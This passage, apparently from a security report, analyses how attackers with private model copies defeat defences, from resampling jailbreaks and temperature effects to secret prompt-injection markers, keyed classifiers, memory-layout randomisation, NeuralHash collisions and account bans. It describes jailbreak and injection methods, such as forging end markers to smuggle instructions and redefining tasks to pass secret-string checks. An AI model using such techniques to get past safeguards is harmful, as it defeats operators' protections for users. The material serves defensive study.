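Notes in a separate database survive when the operator restores the agent's machine. With an identifier like the one for virtual machines, the agent could also detect that someone had restored it, though not what had happened in the time it lost. Novikova and colleagues suggest that services keep their own records of refused and abandoned exchanges and show a summary to the model or to a system that monitors it. An attacker could then no longer erase a refusal by editing the conversation. But if the service keeps a separate record for each account, the attacker can open another account, and the service never records failures on a private copy.

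A record of earlier refusals doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse again. In Novikova and colleagues' tests, the attack still reached 35.6% of goals when every failed attempt stayed in the conversation. A lasting record could do more if it led the provider to close the account. If the provider only shows the record to the model, the model still has to recognise a reworded request as another attempt at the same thing.

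## Whether random sampling protects a model

Language models choose their words partly by chance, so an attack that worked on a private copy may still fail on the target. Developers of image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category, have argued that this kind of unpredictability makes a model harder to attack, and some added randomness on purpose. However, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argued in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomness can make a classifier easier to attack.

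### Repeating one input

The simplest attacker Lucas and colleagues consider submits the same picture over and over until the classifier gets it wrong. The attacker needs no access to the classifier beyond the label it returns. They call the problem the "nag factor", after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in.

Suppose a classifier makes fresh random draws for each attempt and labels a given picture correctly with probability p. It labels the picture correctly N times in a row with probability p^N. If p is 99%, this probability is about 37% for 100 attempts and about 0.004% for 1,000.

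The operator can make the same classifier deterministic by choosing one seed and reusing it, so that the random draws are the same every time. Before the operator chooses, the chance of getting a seed that labels the picture correctly is still p. But after that the answer never changes, so the chance of surviving N attempts is also p. Averaged over the choice of seed, the deterministic version therefore does at least as well:

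p^N ≤ p

This holds only on average, although Lucas and colleagues word it as if it held for every input. With an unlucky seed, the deterministic classifier gets the picture wrong on every attempt, while the randomised classifier would probably have got it right on the first few. A fixed seed also doesn't protect against an attacker who can switch to a different picture. If the deterministic classifier has an independent 1% chance of getting each of 100 pictures wrong, there is a 63% chance that it gets at least one wrong.

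Lucas and colleagues tested the argument on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They used randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. With repeated attempts, the randomised version became less accurate than the fixed-seed version at every vote size, including the 100 copies the defence's developers used.

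The results of larger votes vary less. If there are only two possible labels and the classifier gets 60% of noisy copies right, a vote of 100 copies is right about 97% of the time. The chance that it is right on all of 100 attempts is still only 6%. A vote of 1,000 copies would almost never be wrong, but only because it would give practically the same answer every time.

### Fixed noise and fresh noise

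A fixed seed might be a weakness against more sophisticated attacks, because an attacker who knows the noise could tailor a picture to it. Lucas and colleagues tested this with an attack that uses gradients to adjust the pixels in small steps. Randomised smoothing resisted the attack equally well with fixed and fresh noise once each vote included about five noisy copies of the picture. They concluded that the protection came from the voting, not the randomness. A second defence, which alters a noisy picture to make it more like those the classifier was trained on, also performed almost identically with either kind of noise.

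The third defence adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to clean it, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. The classifier was right on 67% of attacked pictures with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when the defence alternated between two patterns, and 88% with fresh noise each time. Fixing the noise therefore reduced accuracy by 21 percentage points, a sizeable loss, though Lucas and colleagues emphasise that the deterministic version kept most of the protection.

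However, rotating through just three noise patterns worked as well as fresh noise, even though an attacker with a copy could prepare for all three. So the attack may have been ineffective against noise that changed between steps, in which case a better attack would narrow the gap.

Randomness can also make a weak defence look strong by disrupting the attacks that researchers use to test it. With a deterministic classifier, a tester can check a grid of slightly altered pictures to see whether a gradient attack missed any that fool it. Lucas and colleagues did this for a deterministic defence called k-Winners-Take-All. They found 95% of the pictures they knew to be vulnerable by using the grid, but only 63% with a single run of the gradient attack. The defence had made successful attacks harder to find without making them much rarer.

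### Averaging out the randomness

An attacker can prepare for random behaviour by looking for an input that works on most draws. If r stands for the target's random draws, the attacker looks for the change δ to an input x that maximises the average success rate:

average over r of success(x + δ, r)

The attacker calculates the gradient for many random draws and follows the average, a method called expectation over transformation. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so 100 draws leave a tenth of the error of a single draw. Lucas and colleagues describe an earlier defence that randomly transformed each picture before classifying it. Its developers reported strong resistance to attack, but other researchers later overcame it by applying the same transformations while they searched for an attack.

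Someone with a copy of a language model often doesn't need to average over repeated samples, because they can read the probabilities of the possible next words directly. Gradient search on language models already uses these probabilities.

An attacker who sees only final answers can send the same input several times instead. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, tested this on classifiers for tasks such as spotting phishing websites. Each classifier randomised its answers according to its confidence, so if it was 80% sure that an input was legitimate, it accepted the input 80% of the time. This reduced the attack's success rate by an average of 22.9% when the attacker trusted every answer. When the attacker instead sent each test input five times and kept only those that the classifier accepted every time,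 the attack recovered 16.7%.

The filter works because an input with a 99% chance of acceptance passes all five checks 95% of the time, while one with a 50% chance passes only 3% of the time. Filtering takes five times as many queries, which is a much smaller obstacle on a private copy than on a service.

### Where randomness helps

Some attacks on services start from a failed input and look for small changes that bring it closer to success. Randomness can hide the effect of these changes. An attacker who sees only success or failure needs about 20,000 attempts with each version of the input to tell a 50% success rate from a 51% one. Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness helps against query-based attacks, but they advise avoiding it in defences that must withstand an attacker who has the weights.

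Randomness also makes some guarantees possible. With randomised smoothing, a developer can use the votes to show, with high confidence, that no change smaller than a certain size would alter a picture's majority label. This requires fresh noise, so that the votes are a fair sample. The guarantee is lost if the seed is fixed and the attacker knows it. In the experiments, however, knowing the seed did not make attacks more successful once a vote included five or more copies.

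Choosing at random between defences can also help when the attacker has only one chance. Suppose an operator has two filters, each of which misses a different attack, and the attacker has copies of both. If the operator always uses the same filter, the attacker picks the attack it misses and succeeds every time. If the operator tosses a coin for each message, either attack succeeds half the time. When a success is worth G to the attacker and a failure costs L, an attack with success probability p is worthwhile only if:

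p × G > (1 − p) × L

With the coin toss, the attacker should therefore try only if G is greater than L. But if failure does the attacker no harm, they can keep trying, and at least one of ten attempts will succeed 99.9% of the time. The coin toss therefore helps only if something else, such as the risk of a ban, makes failure harmful to the attacker.

*Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang and Chen, 2018) proposes a spam filter that picks some of its models at random for each decision. In the paper's example, a spammer can fool one model by changing a single feature of an email, such as how often it contains a dollar sign. To fool a majority of three models, the spammer has to change two features. If the filter instead picks two of the models and requires both to approve the email, the spammer has to change three. But the increase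 from two to three comes from requiring both models to approve. A filter that always used those two models with the same rule would be just as hard to fool, at least until the spammer learned which two they were.

### Drawing many answers from a language model

In these examples, chance decides which defence the attacker faces, but it can also decide the model's answer. A language model that samples its words can give different answers to the same request, and some may be harmful, so an attacker may get a harmful one by repeating the request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, drew 100 answers to each of a set of unaltered harmful requests at a temperature of 0.8. A language model with detailed scoring instructions rated at least one answer harmful for half of the requests. Cruder keyword matching gave a figure of 100%, but it also greatly overstated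 the success of other attacks.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found a similar rate for Llama 3.1 8B. When the model answered each of 100 unaltered requests 50 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 46% of them. With 1,000 answers per request, this rose to 65%. The attack succeeded most often at a temperature of about one. At lower temperatures the model kept repeating its standard refusals, and at much higher temperatures its answers stopped making sense.

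Resampling also makes other attacks more effective. Beyer and colleagues ran 250 steps of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the suffix search described earlier, and then sampled either one answer or 50.

| Target | One answer | At least one of 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, with extra training to go back to refusing after it starts to comply | 4% | 52% |
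| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when judged by one answer, but less safe when judged by 50. Resampling also takes little computing, since one step of the suffix search took as much as generating about 92 answers. Beyer and colleagues found that the search mainly reduced refusals and did little to make the remaining answers more harmful.

The operator can limit which words the software can pick. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely words, while top-p sampling keeps only enough of them to reach a set total probability. If a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 95%, top-p sampling with a limit of 90% allows only that word, but top-k sampling with k set to 5 still allows four others. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) describes an automated search for harmful answers that each rule permits. On Llama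 3.1 8B, the search succeeded on more than 90% of requests under top-k sampling at every setting tested, and noticeably less often under top-p.

A strict top-p limit can therefore rule out some harmful answers to a particular prompt, however often the attacker repeats it. But a different wording may make the model less certain to refuse.

### Rewording and resampling

An attacker can thus try again either by rewording the request or by asking for another answer to the same wording. Biroli's theory treats the two separately. For a given request and wording, the chance that a single answer is harmful is:

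p = exp(−α − η/T)

Here T is the temperature, and α measures how strongly the model resists the request, whatever the wording or temperature. The number η measures the extra resistance to a particular wording, and it matters less as the temperature rises. Each rewording draws a new η at random, usually small but occasionally large. Resampling the same wording keeps η fixed, so every answer has the same p.

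On average, 100 answers to different wordings of a request are at least as likely to include a harmful one as 100 answers to the same wording, because an ineffective wording makes all 100 answers less likely to be harmful. Sampling the same wording repeatedly makes sense mainly when it takes less computation, which it can because the computer has already processed the prompt.

The formula also predicts success at one temperature from results at another. Suppose that α is 1.8, about the average for the small model Qwen2.5-3B, and that a certain wording works 5% of the time at a temperature of one. Since −log 0.05 is about 3, η is about 1.2. The formula then gives:

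at T = 0.5: exp(−1.8 − 2.4) ≈ 1.5%

at T = 1.5: exp(−1.8 − 0.8) ≈ 7%

If temperature affected all of the model's resistance, not just the part that depends on wording, the predictions would be 0.25% and about 14%. Biroli tested both versions on 100 requests at four temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5, predicting only from results at a temperature of one. The version with a separate α had between an eighth and a quarter of the other version's error.

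Lowering the temperature made little difference to an attacker who could keep trying. In a smaller experiment with 30 requests, single attempts succeeded 9.8% of the time at a temperature of 1.5, 5.6% at 1.0 and 3.1% at 0.5. At 0.5, the attacker therefore needed about 1.8 times as many attempts per success as at 1.0.

The effect should vary from model to model. If the average η for a request is 1/β, averaging the formula over all wordings gives:

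average p = exp(−α) × βT / (1 + βT)

In Biroli's results, Llama 3.1 8B's resistance depends mostly on the wording, while Gemma 2 9B's depends mostly on other factors. With typical values of β for each model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would cut the average success rate by 47% on Llama and 22% on Gemma. These figures are predictions, because Biroli tested temperature only on Qwen2.5-3B.

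The study tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments used the internal noise described earlier in place of actual rewording. Random letter changes fitted the same formula with different values, but Biroli did not test paraphrases.

The formula also can't describe a model at temperature zero. As T approaches zero, p approaches zero for every wording with any extra resistance. This implies that attacks would almost never work, but in practice some wordings work every time.

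### Why temperature zero doesn't stop an attacker

At temperature zero, repeating a request is pointless, but an attacker can still get varied answers by randomly changing the request. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* on models of that time, including Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2. They made 25 random variations of each harmful request, for example by changing a few characters, and collected one answer to each at temperature zero. This raised the success rate by up to 11 to 21 percentage points compared with sending the original request once.

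Lowering the temperature makes the more likely option even more likely, which can either help or hurt the attacker. Suppose a model can begin its reply only by agreeing or refusing, and it agrees 10% of the time at a temperature of one. It then agrees 1.2% of the time at 0.5 and never at zero. If a different wording raises the chance of agreement to 55% at a temperature of one, the model agrees 60% of the time at 0.5 and every time at zero.

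Experiments with other attacks have also given mixed results. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that one attack, LAA, succeeded 2% of the time at temperature zero and 20% at temperature one, so a low temperature can help against attacks that rely on lucky draws. But Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, tested four attacks on open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent pattern. Changing the temperature from zero to one raised some success rates and lowered others, by at most 18 percentage points.

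Temperature makes a bigger difference to how reliably an attack works once the attacker has found it. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes and colleagues sent each prompt that had produced a harmful answer another 100 times. At a temperature of one, the text prompts worked again only about 30% of the time on average. At temperature zero, most prompts either kept working or kept failing. The average success rate was higher at zero on all six models, by at most 8 percentage points.

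An attacker with a copy can tell the two kinds of prompt apart with a few private tests and discard those that fail. A prompt that works on the copy at temperature zero will work every time on a target with the same weights, software and surrounding text. Busy services are less predictable. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 ordinary prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature zero. Answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Two answers can differ by a few words and still both comply with the attacker's request, so an attack may be more reliable than these figures suggest.

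Random sampling is more of an obstacle when the attacker gets only one attempt, as with a planted email that an agent reads once. A prompt that works 30% of the time will probably fail. But an attacker with a copy can keep searching for a prompt that works 99% of the time at the target's temperature, and send only that one.

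## Whether making each instance different helps

An attack tuned on a private copy works on the target because the two are identical. An operator can try to prevent this by giving each instance its own secret, such as an unpublished instruction or a small private change to the weights. Programmers started doing something similar with ordinary software more than twenty years ago, and later attacks on that software showed when a secret difference stops attackers and when it only delays them.

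### Randomised memory layouts

Many attacks on software begin with a buffer overflow. The attacker sends more data than the program has set aside room for, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, including the address of the code that the program will run next. The attacker can replace that address with the address of useful code already in memory, such as the function that runs system commands. If that function has the same address on every computer, the attacker can find it on their own computer and use the same attack on all the others.

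Memory-layout randomisation puts the parts of a program at random places in memory when it starts, so an attacker has to guess where they are. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested it on the web server Apache, running on 32-bit Linux. Apache had no known flaw of the right kind, so they added one modelled on a real flaw in an Oracle product. The layout had 16 random bits, which gave 65,536 possible positions for the function they needed. A wrong guess crashed one of Apache's worker processes, and Apache replaced it with another that had the same layout. A right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. Trying the positions in order takes 32,768 guesses on average. Over ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average and 810 at most.

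Changing the layout after every guess sounds much safer, but it at most doubles the attacker's work. Suppose there are M possible layouts. If the layout stays fixed, the attacker never repeats a guess, and the right one is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere between. The average number of guesses is:

(1 + 2 + … + M) / M = (M + 1) / 2

If the layout changes after each guess, every guess has a 1/M chance of being right, and the attacker needs M guesses on average. For Apache, that means 65,536 guesses instead of 32,768, or about seven minutes instead of four. After 65,536 guesses, the attacker has a 63% chance of having succeeded, rather than 100%.

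Adding random bits helps far more, because each one doubles the number of possible layouts. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit computers to have at least 40 bits available for randomization. Guessing 40 bits at the speed of their experiment would take about 115 years.

### Reading a secret one byte at a time

In 2014, *Hacking Blind*, by Bittau, Belay and colleagues, showed that an attacker could get around the greater randomness of 64-bit systems by guessing an address one byte at a time. The memory layout on 64-bit Linux had 28 random bits, so guessing it all at once would take an average of 2^27 requests, or about 134 million. The attack overwrote a single byte of an address stored in the server's memory, and the worker process crashed unless the value was right. A byte has 256 possible values, so finding the right one took 128 tries on average, and the attacker could then move on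 to the next byte. Reading the whole address took about 640 requests.

A three-digit combination lock has the same weakness if it clicks at each correct digit. It has 1,000 combinations, but a thief who listens for the clicks needs at most 30 tries, ten for each digit.

With the layout known, the researchers' automated tool could find the code it needed and take control of the server. The full attack took under 4,000 requests, or about 20 minutes, and required no copy of the program. It worked only if the server restarted after every crash with the same layout, as common web servers did.

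Re-randomising the layout after each crash stops this attack. If the lock picks a new combination whenever the thief gets a digit wrong, the clicks no longer help, and the thief has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting all three digits right on each attempt. Re-randomisation is therefore very effective against a search that builds on partial success, but does little against blind guessing.

Bittau and colleagues also studied accidental differences by comparing copies of one version of nginx, another web server, compiled for three releases of the same Linux distribution. The copies contained 206, 255 and 323 code fragments of the kind attackers string together, and the program's code started at a different address in each. An attack prepared on one copy would fail on the others, but their own attack still worked because it found the fragments on the target itself.

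*Evaluating the Generality and Limits of Blind Return-Oriented Programming Attacks* (Keener, 2015) suggests that the danger was less general than the earlier demonstration implied. Keener examined 16 network services and concluded that most did not appear vulnerable. About half kept the same memory layout when they restarted, as the attack requires, but some services lacked code fragments that it also needs. Whether a program had these fragments could depend on the system it was compiled on. Of ten versions of the database Redis, none had the full set for the basic form of the attack when compiled on Ubuntu, while three did on CentOS and all ten did on Fedora. However, Keener inspected the programs without attacking them, and three quarters of the precompiled ones had the fragments for an easier form of the attack.

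### Secret text in the prompt

Automated attacks on language models also build on partial success, by scoring each failed attempt and improving on the best ones. Changing the target between attempts might therefore disrupt them. But an attacker with a copy can make the same kind of changes in private and look for an attack that works under nearly all of them, just as attackers average over random noise. If an attack works without knowledge of the defender's changes, keeping them secret gives no protection against it, even if nobody could guess them.

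Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, give a formula that separates the two possibilities. Their defence puts a pair of markers around untrusted text and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the markers can write a false end marker and put instructions after it. To prevent this, the defence picks a pair at random from a list of n for every request. If q is the chance that an attack works without the right markers, and a correct guess always succeeds, the attacker's overall chance is:

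P = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × q

The list had 84 pairs, with an average q of at most 5%, which gives a P of about 6.1%. An endless list would lower P only to 5%. Once the list is fairly long, almost all of the remaining risk comes from attacks that ignore the markers. Wang and colleagues tried a fixed set of 1,200 attack texts, whose success rates ranged from 1.8% on GPT-3.5 to 8.2% on Llama 3.3 70B. An attacker who tuned the text against the defence would try to raise q, which does not depend on the length of the list.

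Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, replaced the list of 84 markers with new markers for each request, each containing a 96-bit code. On Llama 3.3 70B, one attack that used altered spelling and a tone of urgency had succeeded 88% of the time with the list, and it still succeeded 38% of the time with the new markers, even though nobody could guess the codes. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate went from 45% to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Secrecy probably doesn't explain the improvement on Llama, because the attack text was fixed in advance and the model never revealed a marker in those runs. The new markers may instead have been clearer boundaries.

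Using new markers for each request limits the damage from a leak. The model repeated its markers every time a test message asked it to, but a marker from one request is useless in the next. Shacham and colleagues similarly argued that changing a memory layout frequently helps if the attacker learns the layout in some way other than guessing.

Other defences use a secret test. *DataSentinel* (2025) gives a model some untrusted text along with an instruction to repeat a secret string while ignoring the text. If the model doesn't repeat the string, the text has probably taken control. In the experiments the string had seven characters, and letters and digits can form about 3.5 trillion such strings. Nasr and colleagues got past the test without guessing the string. Their attack redefined the task so that the text still passed the test, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80%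 accuracy, about as well as with no defence. MELON's secret is the harmless request that it substitutes for the user's, and the attack on it usually succeeded without knowledge of the design.

An attacker rarely needs the exact words of an operator's system prompt, even though the prompt can be pages long and impossible to guess word for word. The adaptive attacks that beat prompt-level defences worked by trying inputs and watching the results while the protective instructions were in place. A secret prompt is more useful against an attacker who can't query the real system and has to prepare everything on a copy.

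### Secret keys for image classifiers

Researchers have tested secret keys more thoroughly on image classifiers. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed applying Kerckhoffs's principle directly, keeping only a key secret. In one such design, *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020), the key is an order for shuffling the pixels within each small block of a picture, and the developer trains the classifier on pictures shuffled this way. A block of n pixels has n! possible orders, or about 21 trillion for 16 pixels.

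*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes three attacks on a keyed defence of this kind, in which its developers guessed keys, averaged over 30 keys at once, and practised on a substitute classifier trained with a different key. All three try to imitate the secret step. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) found that an attacker could leave it out. They kept the defended classifier's weights, which they assumed the attacker knew, and trained a new first stage to replace the shuffling until the combination classified ordinary pictures correctly. They could then calculate gradients through the new stage. Pictures altered using these gradients fooled the real classifier every time, although the researchers never learned the key.

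Rusu and colleagues also built a defence that resisted attacks better, called LINAC. It re-encodes each picture with a small neural network whose starting point depends on a 64-bit key. They tried 100,000 random keys, and the best gave only 57% accuracy, compared with 93% for the right key. Attacks developed on classifiers trained with other keys also worked poorly. When the researchers combined the attacks from ten such classifiers, the real classifier still got 76% of pictures right. The attack that skipped the key reduced its accuracy to 35%.

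A newer defence is meant for companies that build on a public model. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, added ten secret vectors to the input of DINOv2, an open image model, without changing its weights. Attacks prepared on the public version left the largest model with 0.3% accuracy without the vectors and 63% with them. But the attacker in this test did not account for the defence. Training the vectors took about 200 short steps, so an attacker could easily train their own set and practise against it. Pulfer and colleagues mention this but did not test it.

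Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) tested attackers who take the defence into account in *Provable Adversarial Detection*. Their detector makes a second version of each picture by rounding every pixel value up or down to a nearby prime number, according to a secret bit. It then compares how the two versions relate to other pictures, because an attacker's changes tend to affect the two differently. A small colour picture has 3,072 secret bits. The attackers knew everything except the bits, and optimised their pictures against the range of values the bits could take. This lowered the detector's accuracy but left it well above chance.

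| Defence | Secret | Attack without the secret | Normal result | Result under this attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block shuffling | Order of the pixels in a block | Replaces the secret step | 97% of pictures right | 0% |
| LINAC | 64 bits | Replaces the secret step | 93% of pictures right | 35% |
| Robustness Tokens | Ten trained vectors | Ignores the defence | 86% of pictures right | 63% |
| Prime rounding | 3,072 bits | Allows for all possible keys | 95–98% accuracy in detecting most ordinary attacks | 84–90% |

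The size of the secret is a poor guide to how well these defences work. Block shuffling had more than enough possible keys to rule out guessing, but it failed completely. The results in the last two rows may be too favourable, because the defences' developers ran the tests themselves. Block shuffling also passed its developers' tests, but other researchers broke it about two years later.

### Several models instead of one

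An operator can also vary the model itself. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes moving target defence, which can mean choosing at random among several models for each request. With four models, the only secret is which one answers, which amounts to two bits. An attacker who keeps trying will soon reach the weakest model, as happened when Claude Opus 4.8 answered some requests in place of Fable 5.1. Requiring all the models to approve an action avoids this problem, but it takes more computing and blocks more legitimate requests. An attacker with copies of all four can also search for an input that works on every one. Such inputs probably exist, because readable attacks often transferred between different developers' models.

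The operator can instead permanently assign each customer one of the four models. An attack that works on only one model then reaches a quarter of the customers instead of all of them. This barely slows someone targeting a particular customer, who may need up to four attacks instead of one. But someone who plants a web page to attack as many agents as possible loses most of the victims. A few variants can therefore limit mass attacks even when an attacker can easily try every variant against a single target.

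Making each instance different helps only if the variants have different weaknesses. Fine-tuning one base model several times is the cheapest way to make variants, but they may share many of its flaws. Training each model from scratch should produce greater differences, though even models from separate companies share some weaknesses. The classifiers in the LINAC experiments seem to have shared fewer, perhaps because each was trained on images encoded with its own key. Each language model would probably need a complete training run to learn a private encoding of text, which would cost far more than training a small image classifier.

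An older proposal varies a check on the model instead. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) monitors a classifier's internal values and treats certain unusual values as signs of an attack. A key determines which values to check and what ranges to allow, so two copies of the same classifier can have different checks. The operator can also change the key after an attack. An attacker who finds an input that keeps most internal values normal would still pass the checks set by many different keys.

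Personal memory makes instances different without anyone planning it. An assistant may have thousands of words of notes about its user that no stranger has read. But the model receives these notes as text, like a system prompt, so an attacker can invent notes for a few hundred plausible users, give them to a private copy, and keep an attack that works for nearly all of them. The notes are a greater obstacle to an attack that has to mention something personal, such as a message pretending to come from the user's sister. They can also support a check outside the model, such as a rule that the assistant may pay only people the user has paid before. The studies of secret markers and hidden tests didn't cover personal memory, so how much it weakens an attack in practice is unknown.

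### Apple's NeuralHash

Apple planned to put the same model on every iPhone and keep a second check private. In August 2021 it announced a system for detecting known images of child sexual abuse in photos that people uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. NeuralHash, a neural network on the phone, would turn each picture into a short code that was meant to stay the same if the picture was slightly altered. The system would compare these codes with those of known illegal images. Apple could examine the matching pictures only after an account had about 30.

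Apple had already included a version of NeuralHash in its operating systems. Later that month, a developer extracted it and published instructions for running it on an ordinary computer. Within a day, other people had made collisions, which are pairs of different pictures with the same code. The weights let them adjust a picture step by step until its code matched that of another picture. Someone might have used the method to make harmless pictures that matched the database, and sent them to a victim to get the victim's account flagged.

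Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one, and that its servers would also check every match with a different, unpublished image-matching method before any person saw the picture. An attacker would have had to fool both methods while holding a copy of only one. The attacker also wouldn't learn whether a picture had passed the server's check, so they couldn't use the result to improve the next attempt. At best, they could make pictures that fooled NeuralHash and hope that some also fooled the second method.

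The second check protected only against false matches, because a picture that NeuralHash failed to match would never have reached it. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, so attackers never tested the private check.

### Monoculture and the cost of variety

Security researchers call it a monoculture when most computers run the same software, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. A monoculture most helps worms, which are programs that spread by themselves, because they use the same fixed attack on every machine they find. Shacham and colleagues thought that the only benefit of memory randomisation on 32-bit computers was to slow worms down a little. Keener mentions a US Navy project that aimed to build every copy of a program differently, so that an attack on one system wouldn't work in the same way on another.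 There is a similar worry about AI, because many products are now built on a few open models.

Variety among models makes it less likely that everyone is vulnerable at once but more likely that someone is. Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, independently of the others. If everyone uses the same model, there is a 10% chance that everyone is vulnerable. If users are spread over all five, that chance falls to one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one model has a flaw rises to 41%. A country that wants its hospitals and banks to keep working should therefore prefer several models, while a company choosing whether to give one model or all five access to the same customer database should prefer one, since an attacker needs to get through only one of the five to reach the data. Real models share weaknesses, so the benefit of variety is smaller than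 in this example.

Randomised programs are also harder to debug and support, as Shacham and colleagues note, because a fault may appear under one layout but not another. Finer shuffling could use more memory too, because programs normally share a single copy of a common library and can't do so if each one has the library's functions in a different order.

Keeping several large language models would take even more resources. Anthropic's coding test with the Shade attacker takes 8,000 attempts for one model, so ten variants would need 80,000. Ten variants the size of Kimi K3 would take up nearly 16 terabytes, and a server couldn't process requests for different variants in one batch as it does for a single model. Secret markers and Pulfer and colleagues' vectors avoid most of this overhead because they leave the weights unchanged, but that also leaves the model's underlying weaknesses in place.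 LINAC changes more of the classifier's input, but encoding a picture takes as much computing as running a large classifier on it.

Repair work also grows with the number of variants. When someone finds a new attack, the operator has to test it on every variant, retrain those that fail, and check that the retraining hasn't damaged anything else. Until then, customers on unrepaired variants remain exposed to an attack that may already be public.

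## Rate limits, bans and the price of an attempt

A provider can also leave its model unchanged and limit how often anyone can attack it. Websites have long protected passwords this way. The limit works only while every attempt has to go through the provider's servers, because it doesn't affect a copy running on the attacker's own machine.

### Guessing online and offline

Someone who tries passwords on a login page is guessing online, and the website can count the failures. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the US standards agency's current rules for login systems, limits a site to 100 failures in a row on one account before it must disable that way of logging in. At that limit, an attacker has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random six-digit code. NIST chose the limit to balance this risk against the trouble of recovering locked accounts. In an appendix, NIST adds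 that attackers could lock people out by deliberately entering wrong passwords, so passwords need to be complex enough for a site to allow a reasonable number of mistakes.

Someone who has stolen a site's password file can guess offline, where the site can't count failed attempts. The file normally holds hashes, which are scrambled versions of the passwords, so the thief scrambles each guess and looks for a match. A computer that makes a million guesses a second can try every six-digit code in one second.

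Since a limit can't help here, NIST's rules make each guess less likely to succeed and increase the computation it takes. A password that is a user's only protection must have at least 15 characters. The site must use a hashing method that it can make more demanding as computers get faster. It must also add a salt, a value stored with each password and hashed along with it, so that two people with the same password have different hashes and the thief has to attack each account separately. NIST also recommends a further step with a secret key, stored apart from the file, which makes guessing impractical for a thief who doesn't have the key.

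Phones are an intermediate case, because the attacker may hold the device that counts the failed attempts. For a PIN that unlocks a login key on a device, NIST allows ten wrong entries in a row, which gives a thief a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN. This limit works only if the thief can't reset the counter. In 2016 Sergei Skorobogatov, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, reset the counter on an iPhone 5c, which kept its record of failed passcodes in an ordinary memory chip. He removed the chip and copied its contents, tried a few passcodes, and then restored the earlier contents, which erased the record of the failures. With this method, trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would take about 40 hours. For its highest security level, NIST requires protected hardware to check the PIN.

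Simply lengthening a password can make every offline guess billions of times less likely to work, but an AI provider has no equivalent defense.

Under NIST's rules, a site must not reset its count of failed attempts when it sends a user a new one-time code. A chat service that counted refusals separately for each conversation would make the mistake this rule prevents, because an attacker could reset the count by starting a new conversation.

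### The chance of success before a ban

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failure ends the attacker's access with probability d. Let S be the chance that the attacker succeeds before losing access. The attacker either succeeds on the first attempt, or fails without a ban and is back at the start:

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives:

S = p / (p + d − pd)

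The table shows what this means for an attacker with one account and an attacker with a hundred, assuming a ban on one account doesn't affect the others.

| Success per attempt (p) | Ban per failure (d) | One account | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% | practically 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | practically 100% |

Even a provider that catches half of all failures will probably lose to someone with a hundred accounts. Bans do make the attack more expensive. The attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, with or without bans, and each ban means buying another account. If an attempt costs a and an account costs c, the average cost of one success is:

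a/p + c × [1 + d(1 − p)/p]

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of getting the account banned, the attacker needs on average 100 attempts and about 11 accounts. At one cent per attempt and $1 per account, a success costs about $12. If every account requires an identity that costs $200 to fake or steal, a success costs about $2,200. Doubling the price of an account raises the total cost about as much as doubling the chance of a ban.

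If the provider can tell that a hundred accounts belong to the same attacker, it can ban them all after one failure, so they help the attacker little more than a single account would. The formula also gives every attempt the same chance of success, but if the attacker's goals vary in difficulty, the hardest ones would use up most of the accounts.

An attacker with a private copy can avoid most of these costs. Suppose they practise on the copy until an attack works half the time before trying it on the real service. At a ban rate of 10%, they then need two attempts and 1.1 accounts on average, because nearly all their failures happened on the private copy, where they couldn't be banned.

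### Freysa's rising fees

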